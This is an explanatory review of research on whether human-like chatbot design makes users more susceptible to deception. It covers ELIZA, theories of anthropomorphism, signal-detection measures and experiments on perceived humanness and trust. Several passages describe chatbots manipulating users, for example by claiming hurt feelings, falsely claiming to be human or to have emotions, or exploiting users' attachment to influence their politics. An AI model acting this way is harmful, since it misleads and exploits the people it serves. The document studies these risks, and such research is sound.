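# How human-like AI systems affect users' susceptibility to deception

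## What it means to be deceived by a human-like AI system

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. People do it with animals and cars, and they do it readily with computer programs that hold a conversation. The makers of such programs often encourage it with a name, a voice, informal language or expressions of sympathy. Many critics argue that this human-like design makes users easier to deceive and manipulate, because people who see a chatbot as something like a person will trust it more or grow fond of it. Researchers have tested some steps in this causal chain far more than others.

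### ELIZA and its users

The worry about being deceived by human-like AI is about as old as the chatbot. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is usually considered the first chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent a chatbot. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the procedure in enough detail that it no longer seemed magical. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and tried the templates attached to the highest-ranked one. A template for "you" and "me" would split "It seems that you hate me" into four parts. A second rule then dropped the first part, swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you", without any representation of what hating is. If the program found no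 keyword, it printed a remark without content or returned to something earlier in the conversation.

ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum picked the role because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, who then credits the conversation partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning.

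Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, remarked in 1966 that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that it was not human, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. He later recalled being startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it, in a passage reproduced in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). His *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) describes the famous case of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum adds that she knew, of course, that she was talking to a machine.

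This is weak evidence of deception, because Weizenbaum reported anecdotes, with no comparison group and no measure of what anyone believed. He also told newcomers to DOCTOR to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave that role, so some of their apparent credulity was people following his instructions. The program's replies quickly got worse when they stopped. A wish for privacy also has more ordinary explanations, since few people want their employer reading over their shoulder. Retellings have made the story more dramatic, such as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, in which the secretary "insisted" that he leave. But the same article also reports that users kept their sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing, which is harder to dismiss.

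### Why people treat machines as people

In 1994 Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber proposed that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, even though they know a computer is not a person. According to *All Too Human?*, a 2024 review of the risks of human-like AI by Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, participants in early experiments were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and saw them as agents. The usual explanation is mindlessness, a term from psychology for falling back on old categories without noticing what is new in a situation. On this account, when a machine uses words and takes turns, people respond out of conversational habit, without considering that it is a machine.

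Most of these experiments measured politeness and impressions, but Youngme Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) came closer to measuring behavior. A computer questioned participants in a reciprocal style, gradually moving to intimate matters. After a puzzle on paper, half of them returned to the same computer and half went to a different one, and each computer presented twenty products. Those who returned to the computer they had confided in said they were more likely to buy. This is an effect on stated intentions, but nobody had told the participants anything false about the products.

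The hypothesis may no longer hold for desktop computers. When researchers repeated early experiments on them some thirty years later, people no longer showed the same social reactions. Later work that Akbulut and colleagues cite suggests that people adjust how socially they behave to the cues a particular technology gives them, rather than responding to every machine in the same way. If so, people may still respond socially to a talking chatbot even though they no longer respond that way to a desktop computer.

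Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) offered a theory of when people anthropomorphise more and when less. It names three causes, which Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, give under their technical names:

- Elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so when a thing resembles a person, that knowledge comes to mind first and skews the guess about what the thing is like.
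- Effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a baffling machine as a mind with wishes gives a quick explanation of what it does.
- Sociality motivation, the need for company. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who had been thinking about their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human-like.

A designer controls only part of how human a chatbot seems. Cues in the product can bring knowledge of humans to mind, but loneliness and confusion depend on the user, so the theory predicts that the same chatbot will seem more human to some people than to others. Babel and colleagues use "human-likeness" for a property of the machine and "anthropomorphism" for something the user does. An experiment that changes a machine's human-likeness may therefore not change how much users anthropomorphize it.

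### Deception, manipulation, persuasion and error

A chatbot might get a customer to open a savings account through persuasion, manipulation or deception. If it describes the interest and fees correctly and she likes the terms, it has used ordinary persuasion, which works by giving reasons. If it says that a refusal would hurt its feelings, it is using manipulation, which exploits a person's biases or emotions instead and can succeed without any false statement about the account. If it promises no fees when there are fees, the customer ends up with a false belief, which is deception in the broad sense. But if the account had no fees until the bank changed its terms after the underlying model's training ended, the promise looks more like an honest error.

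Writers disagree about whether the last case is deception. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) quotes a definition that requires intentional control of information to create a false belief, along with broader definitions that include any signal that conveys a false impression. Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act but also apply the word to human-like design whether or not anyone meant it to mislead, which seems inconsistent. The broad definition is more useful for a question about users, because the customer pays the same fees whatever the intent behind the promise. Intent still matters for blame, and it affects which falsehoods users encounter, because a fraudster chooses profitable ones while errors are more or less random.

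Asking people whether a chatbot has deceived them gives only limited evidence of whether it has. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 220 people about deceptive output from ChatGPT. The most common complaints were over-simplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%), which most people would call errors. The survey measured perceived deception, so it counted only the cases respondents had caught and missed any falsehoods they still believed.

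### Three things a user can be wrong about

A user can be wrong about whether a conversation partner is human, whether it feels or cares, or whether its statements about the world are true. Discussions of "deceptive AI" often fail to distinguish these errors.

The clearest case of deception is when someone mistakes an AI system for a person. In May 2018 Google played a recording of Duplex, an extension of its voice assistant, booking an appointment at a hair salon in a synthetic voice with pauses and hesitations. The employee who took the call believed she was speaking to a person. The media scholar Natale notes in *Deceitful Media* (2021), a history of AI, that some commentators doubted whether the recording was genuine. In writing, at least, such confusion no longer requires a staged demonstration. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that people cannot reliably tell whether a text was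 written by a person or an AI system.

Deception about whether a system feels or cares is harder to identify. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, may become strongly attached to it while well aware that it is software, according to research that Natale cites. It is not obvious what false belief, if any, such a user holds. Babel and colleagues sort systems by what they claim about themselves. At level 0 a system claims nothing human. At level 1 it has human-like features but reminds users that it is a machine. At level 2 it speaks as an "I" with aims of its own, as an exercise coach might ("I believe in you!"), and at level 3 it claims emotions and a lasting self. Babel and colleagues call a machine's claim to selfhood an explicit lie at present, but they are agnostic about whether an AI system could be sentient, so there is some room for argument about a phrase like "I think". A chatbot's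 claim that it has not eaten or slept since yesterday, an example from Akbulut and colleagues, is clearly false.

False statements about the world are what lose people money or harm their health, and this kind of deception is largely independent of deception about identity or feeling. If the Duplex recording was genuine, the salon employee mistook the caller for a human but understood the booking correctly. Someone who asks ChatGPT for medical advice knows she is using an AI system and may still believe a wrong dose. ELIZA could hardly mislead anyone in this way because its DOCTOR script said almost nothing about the world, which was the reason for making it a therapist. The story about the secretary therefore concerns identity and feeling, and it gives no reason to think that ELIZA's users would have believed false claims about the world.

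### Banal deception

Someone who knows that an AI system is a machine but still responds to it socially is not deceived in the usual sense. Natale calls this banal deception and argues that it has been part of AI from the beginning. It involves small illusions built into everyday technology, such as a voice assistant's name and gendered voice. These make the assistant easier to live with, so users have their own reasons to go along with them, much as cinema audiences enjoy an illusion they could see through. Text and voice also leave users to imagine the assistant's age, character and looks for themselves, which makes the result feel personal. Natale thinks this is one reason voice assistants have spread further than humanoid robots.

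In Natale's account, designers deliberately build banal deception into a system, using what they know about human psychology. Users are oblivious to the deception, yet they know they are dealing with a machine. Natale reconciles these seemingly conflicting claims by arguing that users do not think of their own reaction as the effect of a deception. He prefers this explanation to mindlessness because people often play along consciously, as when they wish a voice assistant goodnight, knowing that it will not sleep as they do.

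If deception means a false belief, then a person who says goodnight to Alexa without any illusions about it is not deceived, and calling this deception stretches the term to cover ordinary perception. Natale answers a version of this objection by arguing that fraud and harmless illusion lie on one spectrum and draw on the same mechanisms, and that outcomes should decide what is acceptable. For example, a companion robot that awakens affection seems benevolent, but it no longer does if its maker uses that affection to influence the owner's politics. Umbrello and Natale (2024), in *Reframing Deception for Human-Centered AI*, therefore distinguish banal from "strong" deception and want designers to use the banal kind well while avoiding its risks.

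The reply works as history, but it assumes that harmless deception leads towards harmful deception, which is the claim that most needs testing. A habit of saying goodnight to a smart speaker may make its owner easier to mislead about her pension, or it may make no difference. Banal deception is best read as the name of a possible precondition for harmful deception.

### From human-like design to false belief

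Put in order, the steps of the claim are these:

human-like design → perceived humanness → trust or attachment → acceptance of falsehoods

In *The Benefits and Dangers of Anthropomorphic Conversational Agents*, Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West (2025) argue that chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text, can now match or outdo people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy, and at inferring a user's traits from text. They think telling users not to anthropomorphise these systems will achieve little, because the systems do display human-like qualities in conversation. They call the danger "anthropomorphic seduction": people have always taken an empathetic manner as a sign of a caring mind, and anyone who wants to sell something or spread lies can now use that manner at scale.

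Akbulut and colleagues identify trust and emotional attachment as the two routes to harm. Trust is fine when it matches what a system can do, but human-like systems encourage trust based on a feeling of closeness. People who feel close to a chatbot tell it things they would normally tell only a friend or a partner, and a sympathetic answer draws out more. Attachment gives the system, and the company behind it, influence over what users think and feel. Users might adopt a beloved companion's opinions or hand over decisions entirely, and a manipulator could deliberately exploit the bond. These effects can occur without a designer planning them. Designers choose names and voices, but LLMs also pick up human turns of phrase from their training text. In dialogue data commonly used for training, about a fifth of the conversations contain a statement, such as one about crying at a film, that would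 sound like a claim to be human if a machine repeated it.

The argument that human-like cues make users easier to deceive is plausible, but each step of it could fail. Akbulut and colleagues concede that some cues do little to make a system seem human, and that seeing a system as human need not do any harm. Their passage on manipulation describes conceivable cases and cites no experiment. A human-like manner does not always raise trust, and trusting a system is an advantage when it gives good advice. E.-J. Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, also found that participants felt more drawn to a computer that flattered them but grew more suspicious of its claims and more inclined to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when participants had a second task to attend to, so the study gives some support both to the argument and to doubts about it.

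Sceptics therefore reply that each link between human-like design and the acceptance of falsehoods needs its own test. Chains of moderate effects also weaken faster than people might expect. If, hypothetically, each of the three links were a correlation of 0.4, a respectable figure in psychology, and design affected acceptance only through this chain, the two would correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. A study of ordinary size would probably not detect that. But design may also affect acceptance in other ways. Fluent, friendly prose could make a false statement easier to accept even for someone who never thinks of the chatbot as a person. The safest evidence comes from experiments that vary the design and measure whether people accept falsehoods.

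### Measuring susceptibility

Susceptibility is how likely a user is to accept a false claim, or to act against their own interests, when a system pushes them to. The simplest measure is the share of false advice the user accepts. This measure is misleading on its own because a user who accepts all advice and a user who cannot tell good advice from bad may get the same score. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two kinds of user.

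Give a user a mixture of true and false advice. Call the share of true advice she accepts H (for hits) and the share of false advice she accepts F (for false alarms). The theory supposes that each piece of advice strikes her as more or less plausible, that true advice seems more plausible on average, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average, and that she accepts whatever passes some threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

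d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first number, d′, is the gap between the two averages and measures how well she tells true from false. The second, c, is the position of her threshold. Zero is neutral, and the further c falls below zero, the more readily she accepts advice, true or false. People probably start with c below zero. Natale describes truth-default theory, which holds that people take messages as true unless something makes them suspicious.

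The following table uses invented figures to show two ways a human-like manner could make a user accept more false advice.

| Invented case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 84% | 31% | 1.49 | −0.25 |
| Human-like chatbot, user more willing to accept | 93% | 50% | 1.48 | −0.74 |
| Human-like chatbot, user worse at telling true from false | 77% | 40% | 0.99 | −0.24 |

In the second row, the user accepts half of the false advice, up from 31%, but d′ has hardly changed. She can still tell true advice from false about as well as before. She accepts more of both because she has lowered her threshold. In the third row, her threshold is unchanged, but she is worse at telling true advice from false. A warning to be careful can raise a lowered threshold, though the user will then also reject some good advice. A user who cannot tell true advice from false needs a way to check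 it, and a warning does not give her one.

Whether the lower threshold is bad overall depends on how much of the advice is true. If 900 pieces of advice in 1,000 are true, the user of the plain chatbot judges 825 correctly and the more willing user judges 887 correctly, despite accepting 50 falsehoods rather than 31. If only 500 are true, the user of the plain chatbot does better, with 765 correct judgments against 715. The lower threshold produces more correct judgments when more than about 68% of the advice is true. This is a fair measure of which user is better off only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which they are not when the false advice is an invitation to transfer one's savings. Matching reliance to reliability is called calibration, and a user who is well calibrated to an honest chatbot can still be highly vulnerable to a dishonest one with the same manner.

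Experiments therefore need to include both good and false advice. A study that shows participants only false advice measures only F, and its results could reflect either a lowered threshold or damaged judgement. If a study offers only good advice and finds that people follow it more when the chatbot is friendly, it has measured reliance, not deception.

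## How human-like design changes perceived humanness and trust

Few experiments on human-like chatbots measure whether users accept falsehoods. Most measure only how human the chatbot seems and how much people say they trust it. These measurements are still useful because, if a human-like manner deceives people by winning their trust, a more human-like chatbot should seem more human and people should trust it more. Researchers have made chatbots seem more human fairly easily, but have had much less success raising trust that way.

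### What people find human about a chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in total. For Study 1, the researchers had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. Even more rated it as at least somewhat intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%).

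The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), followed by whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%), how fast it replied (22.5%) and whether it seemed authentic (18.4%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and morality and having a soul were just as rare.

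Three-quarters of participants rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire that used the word, and almost nobody mentioned consciousness unprompted. These results are compatible, since someone can think a chatbot is conscious without thinking that this is what made it seem human. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that the rating scale suggested the idea to participants. "Conscious" can also mean "aware of what is going on", which arguably describes a chatbot that remembers the previous message. The 75% figure is therefore poor evidence that most users believe a chatbot has an inner life.

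The percentages from the open answers are rough too. An LLM sorted the answers into 38 categories, and the two researchers who checked a sample of 100 often disagreed, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the order of the top few answers uncertain, though it could hardly explain a gap between 32% and less than 0.5%.

If users judge humanness mainly by flow, speed and understanding, then almost any competent LLM will seem fairly human even without a name or a face. Experiments that compare "machine-like" and "human-like" versions of such a chatbot would then be comparing a fairly human-like system with a more human-like one. They can test the effect of the extra cues, but they provide little evidence about how a chatbot differs from, for example, a search engine.

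Ratings of humanness also differed by country. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of this gap may arise because people in some countries choose the top of a scale more readily. Experience with AI made no significant difference, which is weak evidence that people will keep seeing chatbots as human even once they are used to them.

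### A more human chatbot that people trust no more

In Study 2, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) and independently varied how human-like the chatbot's presentation was and how sociable it was. The human-like version had a first name, a human emoji as its picture and an informal style, and it varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral tone. The sociable version expressed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable version stuck to facts and the task.

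Human-like presentation alone raised the humanness rating by 0.204 points on the five-point scale, and sociability alone raised it by 0.181. Together they raised it by 0.386, almost exactly the sum, so the effect of each set of cues does not seem to depend on the other. The chatbot's perceived intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

To measure trust, the researchers used questionnaires and a game with money at stake. Each participant received 100 points, worth a small bonus, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot chose how much of it to give back. A participant who sent *x* points and got *y* back finished with

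100 − *x* + *y*

points. Someone who sent everything and got half of the tripled sum back would finish with 150. Someone who sent everything and got nothing back would finish with none. Sending points pays only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, so the amount sent is a reasonable measure of how well a participant expects the chatbot to treat them.

People sent practically the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The study was large enough to rule out differences larger than a fifth of a standard deviation between any two versions, and the data were at least 12 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly in the whole sample either. The human-like version did make people write more messages, by a quarter of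 a standard deviation, so they had noticed the change.

This is good evidence that a friendlier, more personal style does not automatically increase trust, but parts of the experiment's design may have kept trust low. Before the game, the researchers told participants that the chatbot was motivated to maximize its own points, a fairly clear warning against reading anything into its friendliness. The conversation was short and about nothing important. The researchers also turned away about 1,200 people before reaching their sample of 2,400, most of them for failing an attention check, and inattentive people may be the ones who are swayed by a friendly manner. In Lee's experiment with flattering computers, participants grew suspicious of the flattery only when they had no second task to distract them.

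Some effects also differed between countries, which the averages don't show. In Brazil, participants who talked to a more human-like chatbot reported trusting it more, being more eager to use it again and being more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but no added sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with human-like machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at something almost but not quite human.

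These country results are interesting but tentative. Each rests on about 100 people per version of the chatbot, and both concern what people said about trust rather than the points they sent. With six countries, six outcomes and three human-like versions to compare with the plain one, the researchers had 108 comparisons, and about five of those would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and it is too early to conclude that Brazilians are easier to win over with a friendly chatbot.

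### Warmth makes a chatbot seem human, competence earns trust

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that their changes, which made the chatbot seem more human but did not increase trust, also left its perceived competence unchanged. This could explain why trust did not rise, but their experiment could not test that explanation because it did not vary competence. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did vary competence in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*.

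The researchers started from a finding in social psychology that people judge one another largely on warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence. Their 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy in the same way: affective empathy, which is sharing someone's feelings (or, in a chatbot's case, appearing to), and cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone thinks or feels. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

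The table gives the change in average ratings between the minimal and maximal level of each trait.

| Trait the researchers raised | Perceived humanness | Trust | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |

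Warmth had by far the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, and competence had by far the largest effect on trust. A competent chatbot did not seem significantly more human than an incompetent one. The chatbot seemed more human when it appeared to share people's feelings, but people did not trust it more. It also seemed more human in conversations about relationships or lifestyle than in conversations about biology or history, but trust did not differ.

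If a design feature can change how human an AI system seems without changing how much users trust it, or the reverse, then these are separate effects and each needs its own evidence. Writers on human-like AI often treat them as a single step. Kadambi and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that anthropomorphism can produce overtrust and susceptibility to deception.

Warmth did raise trust somewhat, possibly in part because participants also rated the warmer chatbot as slightly more competent (last column of the table). The overlap with competence is even clearer for cognitive empathy. Instructions meant to make the chatbot better at reading people raised its perceived competence by 0.80 points but its perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31, so participants apparently experienced it mostly as a chatbot that was better at its job. Across the four rows, trust rose wherever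 perceived competence rose and did not change in the others. Perceived humanness does not track trust in this way.

The large competence effect is less impressive than it looks because most of it came from the step between minimal and medium competence. The comparison is therefore largely between a deliberately bad chatbot and an adequate one, and it is no surprise that people trusted the bad one less. Warmth also stopped affecting trust above the medium level, which may be why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect of sociability. GPT-4o has good social skills by default, and if even their factual version was above that level, adding more warmth would have no effect.

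Kadambi and colleagues measured trust only by asking about it, and most of their participants were around 20 years old. They found no sign that warmth raised trust more in the competent chatbot than in the incompetent one, although with 58 people they could have missed a modest difference. Their study therefore doesn't support what Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest in their discussion, that human-likeness acts as a "catalyst" for trust when people also see a system as competent.

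These results imply that appearing to be an expert helps a deceiver more than appearing to be a friend, at least over a few minutes. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose in a precise, well-organized answer may be more dangerous than one that gives it with an emoji. Appearing to be a friend may still matter over months, when users have had time to form an attachment.

### Why correlations show more than experiments

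Many papers nevertheless report that people trust human-like systems more. Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in method. Some studies change the design and measure whether trust changes, while others ask people how human a system seems and how much they trust it, then correlate the answers. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) used both methods with the same participants, which makes it unusually informative.

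In one experiment, 1,256 people, nearly all of them American, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was called either "David" or a bot number, had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a human-like or machine-like style. Writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, the photo had a small effect, and the name had practically none. None of these changes, alone or combined, significantly affected trust. But participants who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust (confidence in its competence) and 0.59 for affective trust (a feeling that it cares).

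Reani and colleagues treat perceived humanness as a measure of how much human-likeness each person actually experienced, since the same photo and name affect different people differently. On this view, its correlation with trust shows that anthropomorphism increases trust, and the design had no visible effect because it changed perceived humanness so little. This is possible. The human-like writing style raised perceived humanness by about 0.18 standard deviations, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.09. If the whole correlation of 0.59 between perceived humanness and affective trust were causal, the style would correlate with affective trust at 0.09 × 0.59 = 0.05. A study of 1,256 people has a less than even chance of detecting a correlation that small.

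Schimmelpfennig and colleagues provide a stronger test, because their combined changes raised perceived humanness by about 0.32 standard deviations. By the same reasoning, people should have trusted the human-like chatbot 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations more. The difference in the trust game was 0.002, with a margin of error of about ±0.11. This narrowly rules out the prediction, provided that humanness affects points in a game the same way it affects questionnaire answers, which is a big assumption.

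The correlation between perceived humanness and trust also has simpler explanations. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may rate the chatbot highly on everything. The Godspeed scale, the usual questionnaire for perceived humanness, makes this likely because respondents rate a system from "fake" to "natural" and from "rigid" to "elegant", and the words at the high end are also compliments. Trust could also increase perceived humanness, if people who already trust a system treat it more like a person.

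People who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, yet they rated its recommendation as very slightly riskier, with a correlation of 0.10. Reani and colleagues found two opposing associations behind this result. Perceived humanness was associated with more cognitive trust, which was associated with lower perceived risk, but it also had a direct association with higher perceived risk. The indirect association with lower risk was stronger among people who knew little about finance. They are the group one would worry about, although the study did not measure whether anybody followed bad advice.

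It also matters which human quality people see in a system. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. According to a summary in *The Embodied Hijack*, they found that the mental states people attributed to an LLM and their judgements of its intelligence predicted trust in its advice differently. This fits the contrast between warmth and competence. A single humanness score can therefore combine beliefs that relate differently to trust.

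The meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give more support to the idea that human-likeness raises trust. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) describes two large ones from 2021. Roesler and colleagues combined 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found a medium-sized positive effect on trust. Blut and colleagues also found a positive effect across 108 samples, with about 11,000 participants, covering robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues covered 25 studies of human-like faces from 1996 to 2005. According to *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), it found that the face explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. More realistic faces slightly raised the trust people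 reported but did not affect their behavior.

The robot results may not carry over to text chatbots, because robots are physically present. All three meta-analyses also predate ChatGPT. If today's plain chatbots already converse fluently, designers have less room to make them seem more human than they had with earlier systems.

Haresamudram and colleagues showed nearly 800 people a video of a travel assistant called Otto, which was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four voices, from crude text-to-speech to a recording of a real person. Body and voice each changed how human Otto seemed, but neither had a detectable effect on trust. The participants only watched someone else use Otto, and it made no mistakes, so they had little reason to think hard about trusting it.

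*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 33 studies published from January 2023 to June 2025, only five of which concern anthropomorphism. Four of the five were experiments, with mixed results. Several found no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, warmth raised trust more than competence did when the chatbot was human-like, but the reverse was true when it was machine-like. The clearest positive result came from the fifth study, a survey of people who already used voice assistants. Those who saw their assistant as more human also credited it with more integrity, the same pattern as in Reani and colleagues' data.

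On current evidence, people who find a chatbot human tend to trust it more, but making a chatbot more human-like does not reliably increase their trust. Reviews that do not separate these two findings can overstate the benefits of human-like design. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites four articles as evidence of a consensus that human-like traits improve patients' trust in medical AI. Four articles are weak support for a consensus, especially when experiments in the field repeatedly find no effect.

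### When a human-like voice helps people judge advice

Carter and colleagues were more interested in how well calibrated people's trust in a system is than in how much they trust it. They propose that trusting a machine means being confident that one can predict when it will fail. A user forms an expectation, sees how the machine performs, and becomes more or less confident in the next prediction. According to this model, a human face might impress a beginner, but this should wear off with experience because a face contains no information about errors. A human-like feature improves calibration only if it helps people predict mistakes.

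An experiment with a simulated submarine periscope tested the model. Ninety-three students identified 96 ships with the help of an automated adviser called SAM, which was wrong half the time, and only in haze or fog. SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. It spoke in one of three voices: a monotone, a voice with human-like intonation that rose and fell at random, or a voice whose intonation fell when SAM was right and rose, as in a question, on the part of its answer that was wrong.

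The students found both inflected voices, the informative and the random, more human than the monotone, but only the informative one helped them tell good advice from bad. Their score on d′, which measures this ability, was 4.5 with the informative voice, 2.1 with the monotone and 2.2 with the random intonation. They also improved with practice. The robot picture made no difference to their scores or their reported trust.

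Part of this result is close to inevitable, because SAM's informative voice was a perfect guide to its errors, and the researchers had told those students what the intonation meant and made them practice recognizing it. A beep would presumably have worked too, but the researchers didn't test one. The test of appearance was also weak, because students in the main experiment did not rate the robot as more human than the lens. The robot seemed more human only in a follow-up survey, in which 17 other people saw both pictures side by side.

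Still, the experiment shows that people can be less vulnerable to bad advice from a system that seems more human. The voice that made students best at rejecting SAM's mistakes was also one of the two they found most human. The experiment also suggests that a system that sounded confident when it was wrong could mislead people, because they know what a confident tone means among humans. The random intonation did not mislead the students in this way, but they found out after every ship whether they had been right, so they could learn to ignore it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually gets no such feedback.

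### Trust that survives mistakes

A human-like manner might affect trust only once the system starts making mistakes. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues reported that as an agent became unreliable, people's trust fell more slowly if it was human-like than if it was machine-like, an effect they called trust resilience. People may excuse a human-like agent's errors as they excuse one another's, because they expect occasional mistakes from a colleague but not from a calculator.

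Trust resilience could be harmful even if users start out trusting two systems equally. Suppose a plain chatbot and a human-like one each begin giving ten pieces of advice a day, all of it false. On the first day, users accept 80% of the advice from each. Acceptance then falls by 20 percentage points a day for the plain chatbot and by 10 for the human-like one. After four days, users have accepted 20 falsehoods from the plain chatbot and 26 from the human-like one. An experiment that ended after the first day would have found no difference. Most of the studies above involved a single short session with a system that did not get worse, so they could not have detected trust resilience.

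However, a human-like appearance may reduce trust over time by raising expectations that the system then fails to meet. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* cites a review in which trust in virtual agents started high and declined for this reason. Carter and colleagues mention a study in which beginners put more trust in robots with human-like head movements until they understood what the robots could do.

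Research on LLMs has mostly tested parts of the question. Abramson and colleagues found two studies of how the timing and severity of errors affect trust, but do not list them among the studies of human-likeness. Both reported that trust can recover fairly quickly if the system then performs well, and one found that trust collapses abruptly when the stakes are high. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality during conversation. The participants came to see the chatbot as more human and trusted it more. However, the chatbot did not become unreliable, and being able to control it may have raised trust by itself. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* is more relevant because it concerns how trust develops with a chatbot's performance when the chatbot acts as a friend or a servant. It cites earlier findings that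 friend-like chatbots gain affective trust faster, whereas servant-like ones build behavioral trust by proving competent.

In Kadambi and colleagues' data, low competence reduced trust in a warm chatbot about as much as in a cold one. This counts somewhat, though indirectly, against trust resilience in LLMs, because the drop should have been smaller for the warm chatbot if warmth protected trust from the effects of poor performance. Unlike in de Visser and colleagues' study, however, participants met a series of chatbots with different settings and had no history of good service from any one of them before it went wrong. A more conclusive experiment would let people get used to a reliable LLM, either warm or neutral, and then slowly degrade its answers.

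### Questionnaires, games and advice

"Trust" also means different things in different studies. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured it only by asking participants. Twelve did not define it, and the other 21 drew on nine different definitions. Studies with conflicting results on whether human-like design raises trust may therefore have measured different things.

People do not always act on the trust they report in questionnaires. Someone may say that he does not trust chatbots and still copy a chatbot's figure into his tax return because he has no better one. He may also call his companion chatbot completely trustworthy but never ask it about money. Carter and colleagues describe an investment game in which players preferred partners with more realistic faces but did not entrust them with more money.

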